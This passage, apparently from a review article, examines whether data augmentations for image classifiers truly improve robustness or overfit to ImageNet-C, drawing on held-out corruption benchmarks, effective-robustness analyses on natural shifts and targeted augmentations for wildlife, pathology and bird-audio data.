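| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT 3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 and 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 | 12% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was more than four points better on the new corruptions. AutoAugment, the weakest augmentation on ImageNet-C, also overtook Patch Gaussian. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less exact because Mintun and colleagues used other researchers' released networks, which had been trained with different settings. More of the gain remained on the CIFAR-10 versions, 70% for AugMix and 33% for Patch Gaussian.

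These averages depend heavily on a few corruptions. Almost half of AugMix's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar came from blue noise, where error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues noted that blue noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, so their measure may have overstated its distance from ImageNet-C. When they left out blue noise and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment were only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than standard training. AugMix's gain fell to about three points, or a third of its gain on ImageNet-C. Removing two corruptions after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows how much a slightly different benchmark could have changed the shares.

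The training setup also matters. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, trained their own ResNet-50s and found that AugMix raised accuracy by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on ImageNet-C-bar. The ImageNet-C gain was much smaller than in the original study, but all of it carried over to ImageNet-C-bar. PRIME raised accuracy by 10.0 and 6.5 points, keeping about the same share of its gain as AugMix did in the original study.

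### An independent test of overlap

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, approached the problem without a feature space. They trained one network on each corruption and checked how much it helped with the others. Let $R_c^m$ be network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. For two corruptions 1 and 2, with networks $m_1$ and $m_2$ trained on them and an ordinary network $s$, the overlapping score is

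$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 70%. Noise training then provides half the benefit of blur training, so the first fraction is 0.5. If blur training also provides half the benefit of noise training under noise, the score is 0.5.

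The scores for ImageNet-C showed large overlaps among noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, so the benchmark has fewer than 15 independent tests. Published methods had also improved most on the corruptions with the largest overlaps. For example, ANT 3×3 lowered the average corruption error by 21 points on the eight corruptions that overlapped most but by only 5 points on the other seven.

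Laugros and colleagues then looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C, and found two. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a single value, and "obstruction" does the same to a random square. The table gives corruption errors, where lower is better.

| ResNet-50 training | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Stylized images | 56 | 69 |
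| ANT 3×3 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four methods made the network worse. Both corruptions hide part of the picture instead of degrading all of it, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would handle unfamiliar kinds of noise or weather. But they show that a method can improve a network's score on ImageNet-C and lower its score on another test.

### What counts as training on the test?

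The accusation that a method "trained on the test distribution" can refer to three different practices, and the evidence for each is different.

Noise training sometimes used the exact test corruption, as Rusak and colleagues acknowledged, but AugMix and DeepAugment did not. In the paper that introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues described both methods' augmentations as "disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions". This is accurate if it means that the operations are different, except that two of AugMix's edits alter contrast, as one of ImageNet-C's corruptions does. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also defines the problem narrowly, requiring only that the training data contain none of the test corruptions.

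Mintun and colleagues were concerned about augmentations that look like the test corruptions, and they recommended treating a close resemblance as carefully as an exact copy. Modas and colleagues, who designed PRIME, saw resemblance as a strength. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and used the internal features of a separate network to measure how close the nearest one came to each corrupted version of the same picture. The average distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 25.4 for the clean picture, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. When AugMix and PRIME did not average several copies, their distances rose to 20.6 and 10.6. Some of PRIME's mixtures looked identical to zoom blur, although zoom blur is not one of its edits.

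Modas and colleagues thought that this closeness might explain PRIME's better results. The resemblance is legitimate, since an augmentation that resembled every possible corruption would be ideal. But a scheme could be close to the 15 test corruptions because it covers a great variety of distortions, or because it happens to cover those 15. Both would produce a good score on ImageNet-C, and only a test on dissimilar corruptions can show which explanation is right.

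A researcher who tries many versions of a method and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the method to the test, even if none of the training images look like the corruptions. Lopes and colleagues chose Patch Gaussian's settings by testing on Gaussian noise, and they pointed out that this measure was correlated with mCE. Their choice may therefore not have been independent of the benchmark.

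This kind of selection does not always matter much. Hendrycks and colleagues published PixMix's CIFAR-100-C error for nine combinations of settings. The errors ranged from 30.5%, for the combination used in the paper, to 31.6%, compared with 50.0% for standard training. Selection across the whole field is harder to measure, because researchers may have dropped methods that showed little improvement on ImageNet-C.

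AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment each still kept more than half of their gain on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues were also optimistic about broad schemes, because a scheme that resembles many kinds of corruption is more likely to resemble a new one. Resemblance doesn't explain every loss. Stylized pictures look unlike any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but two thirds of the gain from training on them disappeared on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggested that stylized training mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new benchmark.

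The new benchmark does not seem to be simply more difficult. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owed their robustness mainly to better designs or more training data. These networks' errors on ImageNet-C-bar ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher, whereas error rose for all seven augmentation methods, by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

The charge therefore fits Patch Gaussian well, which trained on one of the test corruptions and lost almost all of its gain on dissimilar ones. The charge seems less fair to AugMix and DeepAugment, which would perhaps help with an unfamiliar corruption about half as much as their ImageNet-C results suggest.

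### Holding out corruptions

Mintun and colleagues proposed treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem, with the augmentations as its training set and the corruptions as its test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic edits for training and 15 corruptions for testing. Researchers normally tune a model on validation data and keep separate data for the final test. Mintun and colleagues wanted them to do the same with types of corruption, tuning on one group and testing on another that looks different.

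Mintun and colleagues say the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the test corruptions for that purpose. For example, speckle noise resembles shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

Later researchers seem to have adopted the new benchmark more readily than the proposed split. *Suppress and Diversify* and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* report results on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions, and the survey by Wang and colleagues includes ImageNet-C-bar in its comparison of models. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also uses the benchmark and cites Mintun and colleagues on overfitting to particular corruptions.

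Some studies still use the four original extras to separate tuning from testing. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), a study of models that must recognise new categories after training, uses them to choose settings and the other 15 corruptions for testing. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness from one network to another, instead trains "teacher" networks on the 15 and tests their "students" on the four extras. Neither study tests on the same corruptions it used for tuning or training, but most of the test corruptions closely resemble one that was used.

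A public benchmark of dissimilar corruptions can also lose its independence once researchers design new methods with it in mind. PixMix, published later in 2021, reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix reduced it to 56.5%. PixMix's biggest improvements were on concentric waves (from 86% to 48%), single-frequency stripes (80% to 47%) and plasma noise (77% to 48%). The fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix mixes in often contain stripes and repeating patterns, so they may resemble these three corruptions.

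The overlap is clearer in Vaish and colleagues' method, which adds a striped wave pattern to each colour channel of a training picture. ImageNet-C-bar's single-frequency corruption is also a striped wave pattern. On a ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and 6.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, but only 2.2 on ImageNet-3DCC, a third benchmark whose corruptions account for scene depth. Vaish and colleagues flagged the overlap between TrivialAugment and ImageNet-C, but stated that there were no other overlaps.

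Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, came closer to what Mintun and colleagues had proposed. They made corrupted versions of 12 medical image datasets, with corruptions that suit each type of image, such as air bubbles on microscope slides. They divided the corruptions into five families: digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific. They trained a ResNet-18 on some families and tested it on the rest, rotating them so that each family was used for testing.

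They measured performance by AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation of the classes. Without augmentation, the average AUC on corrupted images was 84.1. Training on the same corruptions as in the test raised it by 9.2 points, but training on other families of corruptions raised it by only 4.0. RandAugment, a general-purpose set of random edits, raised it by a similar 3.9 points, although its colour and brightness edits overlap with some of the test corruptions. Holding out the test families reduced the gain from 2.1 points to 0.4 on blood-cell images, and from 12.7 to 8.5 on breast ultrasound, the smallest of the 12 datasets.

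## Did the gains carry over to natural images?

ImageNet-C-bar and similar benchmarks test augmentations on unfamiliar corruptions, but their images are edited copies of ImageNet photographs. Classifiers in use also encounter natural shifts, such as photographs from another country or drawings of familiar objects. In 2020, two groups tested whether the gains on synthetic corruptions carried over to unedited images and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that augmentation and most other robustness methods gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of that work with new test sets, and augmentation clearly helped on some of them.

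### Effective and relative robustness

As with mCE, a better score on shifted data may only reflect higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted photographs but loses almost three times as much accuracy.

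They therefore calculated how well a model should do on shifted data, given its accuracy on ordinary data. They took 78 standard ImageNet models, which had no extra training data and no special training for robustness, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The points lay close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes to give more room to accuracies near 0% and 100%. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

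$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. If $f'$ is a model trained with the method and $f$ is the same model without it, then

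$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

Suppose that standard models with 76% ordinary accuracy typically score 64% on a shifted test, and those with 72% typically score 60%. A model that scores 76% and 64% with standard training scores 72% and 62% when trained with an augmentation. Its effective robustness is $62 - 60 = 2$ points, because it scores higher on the shifted test than is typical for models with 72% ordinary accuracy. But its relative robustness is $62 - 64 = -2$ points, because the augmentation lowered its score on the shifted test. A method that raised both scores along the trend for standard models would have positive relative robustness but zero effective robustness. Taori and colleagues argued that a useful method should have positive values of both.

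### Tests on 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 settings. The synthetic tests included 38 types of corruption, stylized pictures and adversarial attacks. There were seven natural tests:

- **ImageNetV2**, a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
- **ObjectNet**, photographs of objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds.
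- **Video frames**, single frames from two collections of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. This makes two tests.
- **Neighbouring video frames** from the same two collections, where a model has to be right on every one of a group of similar frames. This makes two more.
- **ImageNet-A**, natural photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Differences in effective robustness on corruptions therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

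Their results for individual ResNet-50s show the same thing. The corruption column is an average over all the corruptions they tested, so it is not the same as accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 0.21 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 74.6% | 47.9% | 0.55 |
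| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but left the network on the line for ImageNetV2. DeepAugment alone was slightly above the line, which may be a small real effect, since two other standard ResNet-50s scored −0.36 and −0.56. But adding AugMix removed most of that advantage while making the network much more robust to corruptions, so the two kinds of robustness did not increase together.

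Researchers disagree about how much weight ImageNetV2 deserves. Models lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Engstrom and colleagues found statistical biases in how the set was built. Correcting for these biases reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points. If that estimate is right, augmentation had less of a shift to overcome. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the old and new photographs, which suggests that a better classifier could avoid the drop.

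The link with corruptions was stronger on single video frames, with correlations of 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust. On YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures gave 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness, while training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. Video frames often have compression damage and blur, which might explain why these augmentations helped. But the gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts, and the correlation for ObjectNet was −0.01.

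Adversarially trained models show why it helps to report both measures. When models had to classify every neighbouring frame correctly, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But they started out so much less accurate that relative robustness among the ResNet-50s averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, respectively.

Taori and colleagues also checked whether any single corruption could serve as a proxy for natural shifts. Accuracy on some corruptions, such as altered brightness and Gaussian blur, was more closely related to robustness on ImageNetV2 than average accuracy across all corruptions was. Yet models trained on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on the newly collected datasets. A corruption can therefore be a fairly good indicator of natural robustness even if training on it does little to improve that robustness.

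Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had −0.23. The most accurate model in the study reduced the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

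The evidence that diversity was the cause is indirect. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's pictures, or on only 125 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They noted that the larger datasets might differ in the variety or quality of their labels, or that extra data might help only beyond ImageNet's size, but they tested neither possibility.

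### Renditions and blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues read the early version of this work as claiming that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. They tested that claim on the renditions in ImageNet-R and on a new set called Real Blurry Images. They built the new set by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and keeping 1,000 photographs. They used these to compare real blur with the four kinds of synthetic blur in ImageNet-C.

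The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50. The first column covers ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million pictures.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
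| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% |

Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the error on renditions by five to six percentage points, while speckle noise lowered it by less than two. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it by 10.7 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains. The network's error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so greater overall accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The combination also reduced the error on renditions for a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

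These are large improvements, but the best ResNet-50 still misclassified more than half of the renditions. A ResNet-152 with standard training had an error of 58.7%, so making the network bigger helped about as much as any single augmentation. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, lowered the error by only 1.1 points. This is some evidence against the idea that more diverse data is the main way to achieve natural robustness, although ImageNet-21K may also contain few renditions.

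Every augmentation in the table also helped with real blur, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on synthetic blur. Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. But the gains were much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur, about a third as much. AugMix alone lowered it by 11 points on synthetic blur and 4.3 on real blur.

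Real Blurry Images has only 1,000 photographs, so small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes to two photographs. The combination's improvement of 7 points is about 70 photographs, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the remaining errors may have causes other than blur, because photographs that people describe as blurry could also be dark or badly framed. The dataset also has no sharp originals, so nobody can tell how many of its photographs the classifier would have recognised without the blur.

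### Storefronts, clothing and hard photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported three tests on natural images in which augmentation helped little or not at all. In the first, StreetView StoreFronts, a classifier has to identify the type of business, such as a bakery, bank or pharmacy, in a Google StreetView picture. They trained ResNet-50s on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system, then changed one condition at a time. The figures are error rates.

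| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

A change of camera or year made little difference to the standard network, so augmentation had almost nothing to fix. On images from France, the error roughly doubled with every training method. AugMix lowered the error on French images by 1.3 points, while the other three methods slightly raised it on both French and American images. French shops have different architecture and signs, and none of these augmentations reproduces those differences.

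The second test, DeepFashion Remixed, consists of clothing pictures, each with one or more labels. The 48,000 training pictures show clothes at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Eight test sets change the size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the item is hidden. The clothing scores below are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs chosen because they are hard.

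| Training | Clothing, same conditions | Clothing, changed conditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 77.6 | 55.1 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 80.0 | 57.1 | 6.1% |

AugMix raised the clothing score by 2.2 points under changed conditions and by 2.8 under the original ones. Relative robustness was therefore positive, but the gap between the two scores grew slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that only ordinary performance seemed to matter on this test. Surprisingly, style transfer helped more with heavily hidden clothing than blanking out random rectangles during training did, even though the rectangles imitate a partly hidden object. Style transfer raised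 the score from 41.2 to 43.2, while the rectangles raised it to 42.6.

On ImageNet-A, DeepAugment and AugMix together reached 3.9% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for standard training. A larger network or more training data helped much more. But ImageNet-A is an unusual test for a ResNet-50 because it includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy added at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Scores may therefore depend partly on how much a network's mistakes differ from those of the original ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 trained with augmentation probably still makes many of the same mistakes.

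### How far the two sides agree

The final version of Taori and colleagues' paper includes ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models, and it largely confirms the reply. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on ResNet-50. Across all nonstandard models, robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to renditions (0.35). The correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data. For ordinary augmentations, robustness on ImageNet-C therefore predicted robustness on ImageNet-R fairly well.

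DeepAugment also gave some effective robustness on single video frames, about as much as training on a mixture of four corruptions did, but almost none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves stated that no method they tested helped on every shift. The two groups hardly disagree about individual results, but Taori and colleagues emphasize the lack of a consistent benefit, while Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the cases where there was one.

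These augmentations change colour, texture, sharpness and fine detail, and they help with renditions and blur, which change the same things. They help little when the shift is in the objects themselves, their position or the country where the pictures were taken. Similarly, augmentations help most with corruptions that look like them. This pattern is only a rough guide, because the natural tests also differ in their classes, their size and how people selected the pictures.

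Adversarial training gave mixed results on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues reported that one adversarially trained model with extra denoising layers had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse than the standard network.

Some models trained on web images did better on ImageNet-R than any augmentation, but their training pictures may have included renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this suspicion. CLIP models had much higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R when their training data contained renditions, but there was hardly any change on tests of natural photographs.

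### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

A different set of corruptions might be a better guide to some natural shifts than the ImageNet-C average. To look for one, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used their overlapping score to calculate how much training on each of 40 corruptions helped with every other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five correspond roughly to changes of position and shape, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

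To check the categories, they tested 21 models on all 40 corruptions. Models that performed well on one corruption tended to perform well on others in the same category, with an average correlation of 0.67, but the average correlation between categories was only 0.10. A benchmark with many kinds of noise and no colour changes would therefore miss much of how models differ.

Next, they built thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the categories. For each benchmark, they correlated the accuracy that the 21 models lost on it with the accuracy they lost on five natural tests. Benchmarks that covered more categories predicted the natural losses better. Among benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when one came from each of the six. With three corruptions per category, it rose to 0.748.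 Spreading the corruptions evenly across categories also improved the predictions. Among benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the correlation was 0.740 when every category had two and 0.680 when the numbers were most uneven.

The table compares ImageNet-C with the balanced benchmarks of 18 corruptions.

| Natural test | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Average correlation with balanced benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
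| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| Sketches | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The balanced benchmarks predicted results on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A better than ImageNet-C did. ImageNet-C was the better predictor for ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. With only 21 models, a few unusual ones could noticeably shift these correlations, so the average improvement of 0.046 is modest evidence for the method.

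The correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 was 0.857 for Laugros and colleagues but 0.24 for Taori and colleagues because they measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, and more accurate models tend to lose less on both tests. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which subtracts the part of a model's performance that its ordinary accuracy predicts. For ImageNetV2, that part is nearly everything. ImageNet-C can therefore help in choosing among existing models of different quality, but it is a poor guide to whether an augmentation will improve a particular model on new photographs.

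### Tests since 2024

Some newer tests replace simulated weather and camera effects with real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

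Average performance on the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real conditions. The match was much less even for individual conditions:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption only lightens images. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that synthetic images are a reliable enough substitute that researchers do not need to collect real images of such conditions. Their own results for fog and night suggest that this goes too far, at least for particular conditions. They also did not control for performance on ordinary images, so part of the overall correlation may simply reflect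 that better models do better everywhere. They compared existing models, not the same model with and without augmentation.

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested augmentations on pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They generated the pictures with a diffusion model and kept 4,835 that several existing classifiers had got wrong. People then checked that the objects were recognisable.

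| ResNet-50 training | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 | 10.2% |
| Style transfer | 78.5 | 8.8% |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 8.8% |
| ANT | 76.7 | 10.1% |
| DeepAugment | 70.3 | 9.4% |

None of the four augmentations improved accuracy on ImageNet-D, although all of them lowered the mCE. The way the pictures were selected should not have put the augmentations at a disadvantage, because one of the classifiers used to select them was a ResNet-50 trained without these augmentations. However, the pictures are generated, so they do not represent a natural shift, and differences between methods are hard to detect when accuracy is near 10%. The result adds to the evidence that these augmentations do not help with unfamiliar backgrounds.

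In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, a third group (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains real noise and real over- and underexposure, though the camera photographed a flat screen rather than solid objects.

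Their two tests of AugMix and DeepAugment gave opposite results on camera images. In the first, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures. Adding both methods to simpler edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the camera images from 50.4% to 49.1%. In the second, they tested the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues had already trained with both methods. Across all the manual camera settings, it scored 61.4%, compared with 50.2% for a standard ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the scores were 53.3% and 32.2%.

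Baek and colleagues list the released network as trained on ImageNet-21K, which would make the second comparison unfair. But Taori and colleagues count it among the models trained only on the usual ImageNet data. If that is right, the augmentations probably explain most of the improvement. The first test is weaker, because fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures lets a network learn little from such varied distortions. Full training with these methods therefore seems to help with real camera effects, while adding them briefly at the end may not.

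In the fine-tuning test, real camera images worked better than digital edits. When Baek and colleagues replaced half of the training images with photographs from their own setup, accuracy on new camera images rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. Adding AugMix, DeepAugment and the simpler edits to these photographs reduced accuracy to 53.7%.

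## Augmentation designed for a known shift

AugMix and DeepAugment cover a wide range of distortions because their designers did not know which ones a network would encounter, but sometimes the designer can predict the change. An ecologist who puts up new wildlife cameras can expect new backgrounds behind the same animals, and a laboratory that supplies a tumour detector to other hospitals can expect their slides to differ in colour. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied augmentations that imitate such changes and found that they helped much more at new sites than general-purpose ones did.

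### Which differences to randomise

Gao and colleagues sort the features of a picture by whether they help predict the label at every site and whether they vary from site to site. For wildlife cameras, this gives four kinds:

| | Similar at every site | Varies between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the species | the animal itself | the habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Does not help | which way the animal faces | details of the scene, such as the number of trees |

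Earlier methods often treated everything that varies between sites as misleading. Gao and colleagues object that habitat is a reliable clue to species, since wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. Many of the animals are also too blurred or hidden to identify without seeing their habitat.

The number of trees in a picture has no real connection with the species, but a network can learn to treat them as related. If the only training camera that faces two trees photographs mostly zebras, the network can learn to associate two trees with zebras. More pictures from that camera would not correct the mistake, because they would all show the same trees.

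Generic augmentations, such as mirroring, vary only features that are similar at every site and irrelevant to the label. Domain-invariant augmentations are meant to randomise everything that varies between sites, including habitat. Targeted augmentations randomise the misleading site details but leave the habitat unchanged.

### Animals, tissue slides and bird calls

The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 243 training cameras and 182 classes. To augment a picture, a program does the following:

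1. **Cut.** It cuts out the animal, using an outline that existing software has already drawn.
2. **Choose.** It picks a random empty picture from a training camera that has also photographed that species.
3. **Paste.** It pastes the animal onto the empty picture and keeps the label.

The second step roughly preserves the habitat without needing habitat labels. To check this, Gao and colleagues used the cameras' approximate coordinates to paste animals only within the same country, and got almost the same result.

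The second dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours. Laboratories dye tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact colours differ between hospitals. Stain Color Jitter, an existing method, estimates how much dye each pixel contains, changes the amounts slightly and recalculates the colour:

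$$S = -\ln(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = e^{-(\alpha S + \beta)M}.$$

Here $x$ is the share of red, green and blue light that passes through the tissue, $M$ is a fixed table of how strongly each dye absorbs each colour, and $S$ is the amount of dye. The program draws $\alpha$ from a range around 1 and $\beta$ from a range around 0. In a simplified case with one dye and $M = 1$, a pixel that lets through 50% of the light has $S = 0.693$. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $S$ becomes 0.812, and the pixel lets through 44%. The cell shapes, which indicate a tumour, stay the same.

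For bird recordings, Gao and colleagues turned each five-second clip into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They cut out the part with the bird call and pasted it onto a bird-free recording from the same region. They kept the region the same because insects and other background sounds indicate it, which helps identify the bird when the three regions in the dataset have almost entirely different species. They then shifted the picture's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

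### Results at new sites

The table shows results on cameras, hospitals and microphones that were not in the training data. Macro F1 combines the share of a species' examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that species. The score is then averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Task | No augmentation | Best generic augmentation | Targeted augmentation |
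|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumours, accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Birds, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

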